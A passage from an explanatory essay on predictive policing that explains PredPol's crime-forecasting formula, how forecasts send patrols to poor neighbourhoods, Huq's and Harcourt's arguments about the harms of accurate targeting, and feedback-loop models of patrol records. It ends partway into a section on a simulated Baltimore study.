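# How algorithmic policing affects poor neighbourhoods, even when its forecasts are accurate

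## How does a crime forecast send police to a particular street?

Predictive policing means using statistical forecasts of crime to decide where police go or whom they watch. American police forces began using it in about 2009, and Kent Police in England was testing it by 2013. There are two kinds of forecast. A place-based forecast ranks small areas by the crime expected in them over a short period, usually one patrol shift. A person-based risk list ranks individuals by their estimated chance of committing or suffering violence.

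Much of the public debate about crime forecasts concerns whether they are biased or wrong. Accurate forecasts also raise a concern, because officers sent to a street will stop, search and fine some of the people on it, and many of these streets are poor. Residents also experience more crime than most people, so they have much to gain if a patrol prevents some of it. To weigh the harm against the benefit, it helps to know what happens between a victim's call to the police and an officer stopping a driver.

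### Forecasts, lists and hot spots

Police knew that crime clusters in certain places long before they had software to find the clusters. Hot spots policing concentrates officers on small places with much recorded crime, and it requires only a good map. In a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, researchers ranked places by three years of crime, giving more weight to recent years, and sent officers to 60 of them for 16 hours a day, five days a week. The 60 places stayed the same throughout the experiment.

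Forecasting software updates the crime map every shift and assigns patrols of minutes rather than hours. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of an expert workshop, describes three early designs. One used mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Another added seasons, holidays and sporting events to the crime data. The third, risk terrain modelling, identified physical features associated with crime, such as a late-night petrol station where people gather and get into fights.

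The earthquake design was the basis for PredPol, a company founded in 2012 after a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. Its software became the most widely used of its kind. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American agencies over nearly three years.

A forecast is more like an old-fashioned hot spot than its daily redrawing suggests. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tracked the areas that their algorithm chose in one Los Angeles division. On average, the algorithm chose 97% of them again the next day, and 62% were still chosen after thirty days. A resident of such a street would see patrols come back for weeks.

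A risk list gives officers a name, so it directs police to that person, even at home, whereas a place-based forecast exposes anyone on the block to police attention. Chicago's list, for instance, scored people on their likelihood of being a "party to violence", which put likely victims and likely shooters on the same scale.

### The formula

Mohler and Short's team published the method behind PredPol, and two of the team co-founded the company. They divide a city into squares, or boxes, 150 metres on a side (later descriptions give 500 feet, which is nearly the same). Each box has a risk at time t:

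λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day in that box. The software estimates the constant background rate μ from the past 365 days, so μ is high wherever crime has been high all year. The sum runs over the past crimes in the box, each at its own time tᵢ. A new crime raises the risk by θω, and the extra risk then fades at the rate ω. In total, each crime sets off θ further crimes on average. The reasoning is that a burglar who found one house easy to burgle may come back to the street, or that whatever made that house easy to burgle also applies to its neighbours.

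Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let θ be 0.1 and ω be 0.1 per day, so that each crime adds 0.01 to the daily risk at first and about half of that a week later. Box A has a background rate of 0.010, a car theft two days ago and a burglary nine days ago. Its risk today is

0.010 + 0.01e^(−0.2) + 0.01e^(−0.9) = 0.010 + 0.0082 + 0.0041 = 0.0223 crimes per day.

| Box | Background rate | Recent crimes | Risk today | Risk in a week, if nothing new happens |
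|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 2 and 9 days ago | 0.0223 | 0.0161 |
| B | 0.020 | none for months | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| C | 0.004 | 1 day ago | 0.0130 | 0.0085 |

Box A ranks first today because of a recent burst of crime. Box B has had no recent crime but ranks a close second because of its past crime. Box C, on a normally quiet street, ranks last even though it had a crime yesterday.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the records, starting with rough values. It uses these to attribute a share of each past crime to the background and to earlier crimes. With the numbers above, a new theft in Box A today would count as 45% background, 37% aftershock of the car theft and 18% aftershock of the burglary. The software then recalculates the three values from those shares, and repeats both steps until the values settle.

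The software ranks every box by λ and selects those at the top of the list. In the Los Angeles trials, it selected 20 boxes per division for each shift, out of roughly 1,500 in Southwest Division. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studies a large, unnamed American jurisdiction where the number was 24 per district. Suppose the twentieth box in our invented division scores 0.018. Then A and B make the list, but C does not. A week later, if nothing new happens and the cut-off stays the same, A drops off and B stays.

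The list has a fixed length, so a box is included based on how its predicted risk ranks against the others. If crime halved everywhere, police would still visit the same 20 boxes.

### One shift in Box A

Suppose Box A is a block of flats and small shops. Nine days ago a tenant came home to a forced door and phoned the police. Two days ago a neighbour reported a missing car. These are reported crimes, which are offences recorded because a victim or witness told the police. In Los Angeles, the police records system sent the date, time, type and address of each new crime to the company's servers every hour. The program ran at 4 a.m., and commanders handed out printed maps at roll call.

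At the start of the day shift, an officer gets a sheet with 20 squares on it, one of them Box A. She answers calls until she has a gap late in the morning, then drives to the block and logs her arrival on the terminal in her car. PredPol advised officers to spend "about 6 minutes per hour" in the boxes. In Los Angeles, the average visit lasted 20 minutes.

The officer largely decides what to do there. Los Angeles commanders told officers to "get in the box" and left the tactics to them. She might sit in her car where people can see her, or chat with a shopkeeper. A man who had been eyeing a parked van might notice her and go home. The system exists to deter crime in this way, but this deterrence leaves no record.

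Then a car goes by with a dead brake light, and she pulls it over. The driver lives on the block and had nothing to do with the burglary or the car theft. She writes him a citation, asks to search the car, and finds pills he has no prescription for. His possession of the pills is a discovered crime, an offence on record only because an officer found it. If the map had sent her three streets over, there would very likely be no citation and no drug charge.

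The driver's morning is an example of police contact, which covers stops, searches, citations, arrests and home visits. It does not include officers simply being visible in a parked car, and a patrol can involve a lot of one and very little of the other. His fine is also an externality, meaning a harm or benefit of enforcement that falls on people left out of the calculation of where to send police. The formula uses only the times of past crimes, so two boxes with the same crime history score the same even if every police visit to one ends in three citations and visits to the other end in none.

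Some newer software is designed to influence what an officer does as well as where she goes. *A Citizen’s Guide to ResourceRouter* (2021), published by SoundThinking, which sells this rival product, describes five screens. The officer sees a colour-coded map, then a briefing on likely crimes in the area, then a list of suggested tactics that involve no enforcement, such as reminding people to lock their cars. A timer alerts her after 15 minutes, and the last screen is for recording what she did. The tactics are only suggestions, so an officer who sees a broken brake light can still pull the car over.

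### What accuracy measures

Accuracy is how well forecasts match the crime that occurs, and it can be measured in more than one way. It does not cover what happens when police act on the forecasts.

Mohler and colleagues counted the share of all crimes that fell inside the boxes. To keep patrols from affecting the result, they used days when Southwest Division's officers did not have the algorithm's map. On those days, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, more than twice the 2.1% in a human crime analyst's boxes. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1%.

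Few of the boxes had a crime in them. Over those 117 days the algorithm drew 20 boxes for each of two daily shifts, 4,680 in all, and 46 crimes fell inside them, about one per hundred boxes. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported as a scandal that PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were right less than 1% of the time. The comparison is loose because the cities and the crimes forecast differ. But the same kind of performance can produce both the flattering number and the damning one, because burglary on any one block in any one shift is rare even where burglary is common.

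Residents are on the street for all of those shifts, but in about 99 of every 100, none of the target crimes would have happened in the box whether or not an officer came.

Both measures also compare forecasts with recorded crime. Many burglaries and thefts go unreported, so a forecast can match the records well but be less accurate about the crime that actually occurs.

### Why the boxes often fall in poor areas

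PredPol's formula has no term for income or race, but it can still select poor neighbourhoods, for at least three reasons that are easy to confuse.

Some people suffer far more crime than others. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop that over half of Philadelphia's shooting victims were shot within two blocks of home and over 90% were not white. Those figures describe race and place but don't measure income directly. Ratcliffe also warned against inferring crime directly from poverty, because violence in some big cities has swung widely over a decade in which poverty barely changed. He put more weight on opportunity, meaning places where crime is easy to commit. Risk terrain models use the locations of bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and at least the vacant buildings are rare on rich streets.

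A forecast can only draw on burglaries that somebody reports, and some groups call the police more readily than others. These differences could raise or lower a poor area's forecast. If people there have given up on calling, the forecast will understate crime and the area will get fewer patrols than the true rate would justify. Where patrols go also depends on which crimes police choose to forecast, because a map of burglary and robbery will look different from a map of tax evasion, however good the data. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at the same workshop, knew of no place-based system aimed at fraud or white-collar crime.

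The third reason is past enforcement. Drug and disorder records reflect where officers have been looking, so a forecast that learns from them will tend to send officers back to the same places (a later section covers this feedback loop). The problem is much bigger for a force that feeds in drug arrests than for one that feeds in stolen cars. The Los Angeles trials used burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which police mostly learn about from victims. Jabri's jurisdiction used assault, robbery, vehicle crime and reports of shots fired, and added burglary in 2019. SoundThinking says it leaves out arrests, drug offences and traffic stops to avoid this problem.

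### What is in use in 2026

Most of the famous names in predictive policing have disappeared. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, the company's home town, banned predictive policing the same year. In 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica, saying that the term "predictive policing" had come to include facial recognition and predictions about individuals, and that it did not want to be associated with them. The two best-known risk lists have also ended. Chicago shut its list down in 2019, and in 2024 the sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, agreed to end a programme that had sent deputies repeatedly to the homes of people it flagged.

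Crime forecasting software is still sold, but under different names. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reported in July 2026 that SoundThinking had absorbed Geolitica's clients. SoundThinking had bought the other major forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018, according to EFF, a digital rights group. It now sells ResourceRouter as a tool for "patrol operations", and SoundThinking (2025) said that the number of customers more than doubled in 2024. The product's most likely buyers are short-staffed departments. The phrase "predictive policing" now rarely appears in the sales material, which makes it harder for residents to find out whether their police use crime forecasts.

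Britain is openly expanding the practice. Amnesty International UK found in 2025 that at least 33 police forces had used prediction tools, 32 of them for places and 11 for individuals. The Home Office has since given the 27 forces that cover 90% of knife crime in England and Wales a map of knife crime hotspots, precise to a tenth of a square kilometre, or about four PredPol boxes. The government's announcement, *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, says those places will get more patrols, knife-detecting arches and live facial recognition. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) describes a more ambitious, AI-powered map that will mark concentrations of knife crime, theft and anti-social behaviour street by street.

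Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast an individual's offending by profiling, but not systems that forecast where crime will happen. In the United States, forecasting about individuals continues in less visible forms. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page carried a 404 Media investigation into Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

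## How can an accurate forecast do harm?

Researchers who want to make an algorithm fair usually check its inputs and outputs. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) argue in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that these checks miss many harms, which appear only once the system is running. They write that an "unbiased" algorithm "can still have unfair consequences or externalities".

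Overdorf and colleagues give the example of Waze, a navigation app that takes drivers down side streets to avoid traffic. Waze could give every driver an equally good route and still fill a residential street with cars. The people who live there may not use the app, so its calculation leaves them out. Another of their examples is Uber, which could give drivers of every race the same access to riders while holding down everyone's pay. The researchers think predictive policing has the same problem. A police force could adjust its system to treat every group alike, and the results would probably still be unjust if nobody had considered what predictive policing does to vulnerable people.

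The position paper contains no measurements, so it explains how the harm could arise but not how large it is. In Box A, for example, the driver's fine also leaves his family with less money, a loss that PredPol's formula does not include.

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists the assumptions that cause standard fairness tests to miss such harms. One is that a decision about one person affects nobody else, although refusing one family member a loan can make it harder for another to repay theirs. Another is that the same decision harms everyone equally. A third is that all decisions happen at once, so people can't change their behaviour in response. These assumptions are unrealistic for policing, because an arrest affects the whole household, a fine hurts more if you have no savings, and patrols are meant to change what people do.

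### Why false alarms are the wrong measure

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has made this argument in the most detail. He writes about race rather than income, but much of what he says also applies to poor neighbourhoods.

*Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (Huq, 2019) discusses a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among Florida defendants who had not reoffended within two years, COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants as high-risk, but only 23% of white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true, as some invented numbers show.

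Suppose that in each of two groups, half of the people with high scores reoffend, as do a tenth of those with low scores. In the first group, 60 out of 100 people have high scores. Of the 66 who don't reoffend, 30 (45%) had high scores. In the second group, only 20 out of 100 have high scores. Of the 82 who don't reoffend, 10 (12%) had high scores. These percentages are the false-positive rates, the share of people who don't reoffend but were given high scores. A given score indicates the same risk in both groups, but the false-positive rate is nearly four times as high in the first. When groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, it is generally impossible to equalise both the risk that a score indicates and the false-positive rate.

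Huq gives four reasons for rejecting the common criticism that the injustice lies in the gap in false-positive rates. An officer or judge has to act before anyone knows who will offend, so the false-positive rate depends on information they could not have had. American law also accepts many mistaken stops, since an officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone. The gap follows from applying a single standard to groups with different risks. Finally, closing it can place needless burdens on the minority.

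Huq's most important reason is that coercing a guilty person also harms other people. When police arrest a man who was carrying drugs, his children may lose a parent for a while, and strangers may become a little more suspicious of people who look like him. Huq sees no reason to think that these harms are smaller because the man was guilty, but a false-positive rate doesn't count them.

I would not give the four reasons equal weight, if only because an auditor can count false positives afterwards.

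It is also strange that Huq relies on the law's tolerance of mistaken stops, since he thinks American law on racial equality is badly wrong. But the last reason applies however accurate the forecast is, and it is enough to show that false-positive rates don't measure all of the harm.

### Net burden

Huq proposes measuring net burden instead, which is the total harm that enforcement does to a group minus the crime reduction and other benefits the group receives. He chooses this measure because he mainly worries that criminal justice keeps Black Americans at the bottom of a racial hierarchy, and a policy that harms them more than it helps them worsens their position.

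A system could pass this test even if it stopped Black residents more often than white ones, as long as it prevented enough crime against Black residents. Stopping both groups equally often would not guarantee that a system passed. Huq would generally reject a policy that benefited society as a whole by making a disadvantaged minority worse off overall. If a policy benefited both groups but the majority more, he would usually keep it and look for other ways to narrow the gap.

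Harms and benefits are easier to weigh if both fall within the same group. Huq assumes that they mostly do, because most crime has a victim and an offender of the same race. Something similar can hold for neighbourhoods, depending on the crime. Preventing a shooting mostly helps people who live nearby, but preventing thefts from cars outside a station may mostly help commuters, while residents put up with the police stops.

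### When is a stop worthwhile?

Huq makes his argument in words and with a graph, but it also fits into one line of algebra. Suppose a stop has a probability p of preventing a harm worth B. It costs the person stopped c, and it costs other people s. The expected benefit is pB, so the stop is worthwhile only if pB is greater than c + s, which means

p > (c + s) / B

The right-hand side is the threshold, the lowest probability at which a stop does more good than harm. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

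| Harm prevented (B) | Cost to the person stopped (c) | Cost to others (s) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.10% |

Suppose a stop has a 7% chance of preventing a minor offence, and preventing it is worth 100, so the expected benefit is 7. The stop costs the police 5 and other people another 5, so it does more harm than good. Police who ignore the cost to others will still make the stop, because 7 is more than their own cost of 5. This can happen even when the 7% forecast is exactly right, because an accurate forecast helps police estimate the chance of preventing an offence but not the cost to others.

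*Judging Justice* (2023) makes a related criticism of economists' tests for bias in police searches. These tests treat unbiased policing as efficient policing, but their idea of efficiency leaves out externalities, especially the harm to innocent people whom police search.

If preventing a serious crime is worth 10,000, a 7% chance of preventing it is worth 700, and it hardly matters whether the harm is 5 or 10. Huq therefore treats spillovers, his word for the harms to others, as negligible for crimes such as murder and armed robbery. For public order offences, he thinks spillovers are likely to be about as large as the direct harms and benefits.

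Huq's rule for serious crime has a limit, because the threshold still doubles in the lower half of the table. If a stop has only a 0.07% chance of preventing the serious crime, its expected benefit is again 7, and the harm to others again determines whether the stop is justified. Huq's example is a bail hearing, where the defendant may be quite likely to commit a violent crime. A patrol officer who stops drivers to prevent a shooting is usually dealing with much smaller probabilities. Jailing someone before trial also harms their family far more than a traffic stop does, so s is probably higher than 5 in a bail case.

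An accurate forecast of crime doesn't show how much crime a stop would prevent. Risse and Zeckhauser point out in *Racial Profiling* that stopping and searching people may not be an effective way to prevent crime, so a high rate of offending isn't enough to justify stops. The software expected 0.0223 crimes in Box A that day. Suppose the officer's visit halves that number, and each crime does 100 units of harm. The visit then prevents about 1.1 units of harm. If she just sits in her car in view of residents, she does them almost no harm. If she also stops the driver, the stop does 10 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 10 units beyond what her presence already prevented. An accurate forecast can therefore justify the visit without justifying the stop.

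Coercion can also benefit others, for instance if neighbours feel safer when they see police stopping cars, and this lowers the threshold. Huq admits that governments have collected very little information about these effects, and that existing risk tools estimate the benefits of coercion but not its harms.

### Different thresholds for different groups

Huq argues that the spillovers from enforcement are larger for Black Americans. One of his reasons is that police and other citizens treat Black men as potential criminals, even those who have never had contact with the justice system. The law professor Randall Kennedy called this a "racial tax". If s is larger for one group, so is the threshold. Using the numbers in the table, if spillovers are 0 for white residents and 5 for Black residents, the threshold for a police stop should be 5% for white residents and 10% for Black residents. Huq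 wants separate thresholds for less serious crimes and a single threshold for serious crimes.

In American constitutional law, a rule that treats people differently by race has to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test courts apply. Huq concedes that his proposal would be in "serious constitutional jeopardy", and he blames the law for this. He compares the proposal to affirmative action in university admissions. The Supreme Court largely ended affirmative action in admissions in 2023, after he wrote, so the proposal's legal prospects are probably worse now.

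Two people with the same 7% risk would also get different treatment because of their race, which many people think is wrong whatever the consequences. A higher threshold would leave some crimes unprevented, and on Huq's assumption most of the victims would be Black. His calculation includes their losses in a total for the group, but benefits to other families do not compensate the individual victims.

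*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows how setting a separate threshold for each group can hurt every group. In its example, patients benefit from diabetes screening if their risk is above 1.5%. At that threshold, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To make the rates equal, doctors would have to screen white patients with a risk of about 1%, who would be worse off for it, and turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2%, who would have benefited.

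In the diabetes example, a test is equally burdensome for everyone, and the thresholds differ only to make the screening rates equal. Huq uses different thresholds because he believes the burden differs between groups. If he is wrong about that, his rule has the same flaw as equal screening rates, so the case for it depends on measuring s.

The argument could also support more policing. Some Black politicians and police chiefs have believed that their communities needed tougher enforcement for their own protection. Huq thinks they were mistaken about the facts, but he accepts that if they had been right, the threshold should have been lower for Black suspects than for white ones.

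Huq also mentions that a city could set thresholds by social and economic disadvantage instead of race. That would avoid classifying people by race, and it fits the problem of poor neighbourhoods better. But the city would have to decide how to value a poor person's losses. A morning in a police station costs a well-paid lawyer more in wages than it costs a cleaner, so a calculation based on lost earnings would favour stopping the cleaner. Huq rejects this method. He finds it troubling to discount people's losses because they are already worse off, and he expects poorer families to have less money and support to help them cope.

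### Can accurate targeting increase crime?

In *Against Prediction*, the law professor Harcourt (2007) argues that police who target the right group may reduce crime less than they expect, and may even increase it. He developed this argument when writing about racial profiling on highways. It depends on elasticity, which here means how strongly people's offending responds to policing.

Police can make only a limited number of searches, so if they search one group more, they have to search others less. Some people in the groups searched less may notice that they are now less likely to be caught. Suppose a city has 80,000 drivers in a majority group and 20,000 in a minority group, and police make 10,000 searches. At first they search 10% of each group. At that search rate, 5% of the majority and 8% of the minority carry drugs. Police correctly forecast that the minority has the higher rate,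 so they move 2,000 searches from the majority to the minority.

Now suppose that each search deters 0.4 offences in the majority but only 0.1 in the minority. The results are as follows.

| | Equal search rates | Targeted searches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: searches | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Majority: drivers carrying drugs | 4,000 (5%) | 4,800 (6%) |
| Minority: searches | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Minority: drivers carrying drugs | 1,600 (8%) | 1,400 (7%) |
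| All drivers carrying drugs | 5,600 | 6,200 |
| Searches that find drugs | 560 | 640 |

Police find drugs more often than before, and the minority still has the higher rate, so the forecast still looks right. But 600 more people are carrying drugs. In *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review of the book, Shalizi points out that the purpose of a police department is to reduce crime, which is different from raising the success rate of its searches.

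Harcourt distinguishes two offending rates to explain how an accurate forecast can do harm. The real rate is how much a group offends under the policing it currently gets. The natural rate is how much it would offend if police searched people at random. A forecast fitted to current records can at best estimate the real rate. Police can't use it to predict what will happen after they move their searches unless they also know how each group will respond.

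Shalizi suggests that the targeted group responds less because its members may have few legal ways to earn a living, which is plausible in some poor neighbourhoods. But the example depends entirely on the two figures for deterrence. If a 10% increase in searches cut offending by 4% in both groups, each search would deter more crime in the minority, because there is more crime there to deter. Moving the 2,000 searches would then reduce the total by about 240.

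Nobody in this debate has figures for natural offending rates or for elasticity, which is how much each group's offending changes in response to policing. Harcourt says that the data on police searches contain neither, and he relies on what he considers reasonable conjectures. Moskos, a criminologist and former Baltimore police officer, calls Harcourt's claim intriguing, "but more as theory than as practice". Margalioth, in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008), replies that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. This is close to Harcourt's own position, because police who knew how each group responded could search wherever that deterred the most crime, which would meet his objection. But he has shown that police cannot work out where that is from a forecast of offending alone.

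The economist Manski considers how a planner should choose a search policy when the planner knows that more searches never increase offending, but not how much they reduce it. The planner can rule out any policy that is worse than some alternative whatever the true effect, then choose from the rest the policy whose worst case is least bad. This is more cautious than sending patrols to the places ranked highest by a forecast and assuming that crime will fall.

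When forecasts direct patrols to places, Harcourt's argument is a reason to count crime on the streets that lose patrols as well as on those that gain them. Field trials can do this, so his argument is easier to test for places than for groups of people.

### Is it wrong to catch people who broke the law?

The driver in Box A did have a broken brake light and pills without a prescription. One could say that he has no complaint, and that police who find more offenders are doing their job. The writer Heather Mac Donald made a similar argument about New Jersey, where 53% of the drivers in one set of consent searches were Black. She said that if Black drivers carried drugs more often, the figure reflected "good law enforcement".

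An article from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, accepts her premise for the sake of argument and supposes that 80% of searches find something, whatever the driver's race. White drivers made up 21% of those searched. Out of every 100 searches, about 11 would be of innocent Black drivers and 4 of innocent white drivers, even though the searches were equally accurate for both groups.

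Police who rely on a good predictor can also end up searching many innocent people. Barnes (2005) found that race was the strongest predictor of which motorists were drug traffickers, yet the Black motorists police searched were more likely to be innocent than the white motorists they searched.

The objection is stronger when the person is guilty. Many people would say that a fair penalty for a real offence should not count as a harm, which means setting c to zero for the guilty. But with s at 5 and B at 100, the threshold is still 5%, because the penalty also harms the offender's children, who did nothing wrong. The argument holds even if the officer did not wrong the driver, since a lawful and deserved arrest can harm other people. A police force that can choose between patrols, warnings and arrests has a reason to take that harm into account.

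Defenders of targeting can answer that crime also harms law-abiding residents. The New Republic's *Suspect Policy* describes police officers, some of them Black, who support racial profiling as an efficient way to protect these residents. This is a good reason to count the benefit they get from reduced crime, as Huq's test does. But counting it doesn't settle how to share the burden of policing, or whether residents' consent matters. Purves's *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* addresses these questions.

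### Is the forecast to blame?

A forecast is only a list of map squares. The officer decided to stop the car, her department decided whether to reward or discourage such stops, and legislators set the fine. If the city had used the same list to decide where to repair street lights, nobody would have been fined because of it. On this view, critics should try to change policing, not the software.

The same forecast can lead to very different amounts of police contact, and a more accurate forecast won't fix a bad response to it. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about fairness tests, which can show that a system distributes decisions fairly but not whether any of the available actions are acceptable.

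But the people who design and buy the software also decide which crimes to forecast, how many boxes to draw and whether to account for the harm stops cause. SoundThinking's decision to suggest tactics that don't involve enforcement shows that a company can at least try to influence what happens after the forecast. Overdorf and colleagues warn against treating every harmful result as a design accident, because the provider may be pursuing the goal it intended. *History, Race, and Prediction* (Gross, 2008) argues that prediction in American criminal law has always involved racial profiling. If so, it is hard to judge the method separately from how police have used it.

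A fair way to assign responsibility is to ask what would have happened without the forecast. Officers would still have patrolled, and a crime analyst with an ordinary map might have sent them to many of the same streets. This approach attributes to the software only the difference, which includes any extra stops in Box A and any stops that no longer happen elsewhere. Huq adds that a new system can be better than the old one and still be unjust, since the old one may have been very unfair. But if the analyst would have sent the officer to Box A anyway, the driver would have been fined even without the software.

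## Would the harm disappear if the data and the detection were perfect?

Critics of predictive policing often argue both that its forecasts are wrong, because police records show where officers have been looking, and that sending police to a neighbourhood harms the people who live there. These problems need different remedies. Police can correct the forecasts by collecting better records, but if accurate forecasts also lead to harm, some harm would remain even with perfect records.

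### Drug crime in Oakland

In the best-known study of bad records, a 2016 simulation, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed the Oakland police's records of drug crime into PredPol's formula to see where it would have sent officers. It would have sent them almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents, according to Lum's summary for the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016).

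Lum and Isaac then estimated where people used drugs by combining public health data on drug users with census data on who lived where. Drug use was much more widespread than the police records suggested. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) compares two neighbourhoods from the same data. The one with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and the other, picked at random, had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated ratio of drug use was only about 1.6 to 1.

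The comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. Street dealing is probably more concentrated than drug use, so the police records may be less distorted than they look. Oakland's police were not using the formula, and the Los Angeles trials of PredPol left out drug crime, so the simulation shows only the risk of applying the formula to drug-crime records.

### How patrols drift to one neighbourhood

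The distortion can also grow through a feedback loop, in which patrols change the crime records that determine the next patrols. Ensign and colleagues modelled this loop using an urn of coloured balls, a standard tool in probability theory.

One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and spends the day in the matching neighbourhood. If she finds a crime there, she adds a ball of the same colour. A neighbourhood with more records therefore gets more visits, and it can gain records only when she visits.

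Suppose a police officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in neighbourhood A and an 11% chance on a day in neighbourhood B. Ensign and colleagues think she should divide her time in proportion to crime, spending 48% of her days in A and 52% in B.

The urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. The chance that today adds a red ball is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050, and the chance of a black one is 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055. About 52% of new balls will be black, which is the right share. But this slightly raises the share of black balls in the urn, so she visits B slightly more often. Once 60% of the balls are black, the chances are 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 for red and 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 for black, so 62% of new balls are black. At 80% black, 81% of new balls are black.

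The same thing happens at every stage. If the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, then

chance of a new black ball / chance of a new red ball = (0.11 × n_B) / (0.10 × n_A) = 1.1 × (n_B / n_A)

The chance that a new ball is black is always higher than the share of black balls already in the urn, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually reaches 100%, which means a difference of one percentage point leads the officer to spend all her time in B.

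If the two crime rates were identical, the urn would not drift steadily towards one colour, but nothing would correct an unfair start. An urn that began with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because of past patrols would stay near 60% red. If it began with one ball of each colour, every final split would be equally likely, because a few lucky finds early on would determine where patrols went for years.

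The proof concerns only the long run. If the urn started with 50 balls of each colour, it would typically need to hold about 150,000 balls before B got two-thirds of the visits. An officer who finds a crime roughly one day in ten would need about 4,000 years to record that many crimes.

The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and when, as in PredPol, old records expire. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with the Oakland estimates of drug use and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending the officer only to the neighbourhood with the most drug use. That neighbourhood's correct share of visits was 57% or 61%, depending on which neighbourhood they compared it with.

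The model also leaves out deterrence. B's crime rate stays at 11% however often the officer visits. If her presence prevented some crime, she would find less of it there, and the loop would slow down.

### A correction for the loop

Ensign and colleagues' solution is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. When an officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is a different colour from the first.

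Suppose 90% of the balls are black, so she spends 900 of the next 1,000 days in B and 100 in A. She finds 99 crimes in B and 10 in A, which makes B look almost ten times as bad. But she records a crime in B only when the second ball is red, which happens 10% of the time, so she records about 9.9 of the 99. The second ball is black the other 90% of the time, so she records about 9 of the 10 crimes in A. Her new records have a ratio of 11 to 10, which matches the true ratio of crime.

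This works for any mix of balls. The chance of recording a crime in A is A's share of the balls × 0.10 × B's share. For B it is B's share × 0.11 × A's share. Both shares appear in both expressions, so they cancel in the ratio, which depends only on the crime rates. Survey researchers use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to interview.

The researchers then tested the correction on PredPol itself by filtering the records before the software received them. They ran each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, each neighbourhood's share of patrols varied widely from run to run. With it, the shares stayed around the correct values, although they were still noisy.

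To use this method, a force would have to record which crimes its officers discovered and know how likely they were to visit each area. The method also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search every car in B but wave drivers through in A, the filtered records will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues accept that their method might not work in that case.

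### Why reported crime weakens the loop

Victims in A phone the police even when the officer is in B, so their reports can add red balls on those days too. This prevents her from eventually being sent only to B.

Suppose the urn gives a weight of w to reported crime and 1 − w to discovered crime, and the officer spends a share x of her days in A. On an average day, the urn gains

- red balls: 0.10w + 0.10(1 − w)x
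- black balls: 0.11w + 0.11(1 − w)(1 − x)

The urn settles when red balls make up a share x of the new balls. Solving for x gives the following results.

| Weight on reported crime | A's share of patrols in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% (correct) |

With these crime rates, even a small weight on reported crime prevents the runaway result, and equal weights nearly eliminate the remaining error. The error is larger when the neighbourhoods differ more. With the Oakland estimates and equal weights, the neighbourhood with the most drug use would get 60% of patrols instead of 57% in one comparison, and 66% instead of 61% in the other.

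However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, which is more complicated than an urn model, the loop remained a problem even with many reported crimes. They also point out that patrols may affect how many crimes residents report. Still, the loop should be much weaker for car theft than for drug possession.

### What happened in a simulated Baltimore

In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) replaced the two invented neighbourhoods with Baltimore, using the city's crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there. In half of the simulations, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

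The researchers compared PredPol's formula with ordinary hot spots policing, which they represented with two simple maps of past crime, one covering the last month and the other at least a year. They tried eight set-ups, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reported crime, and with either all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

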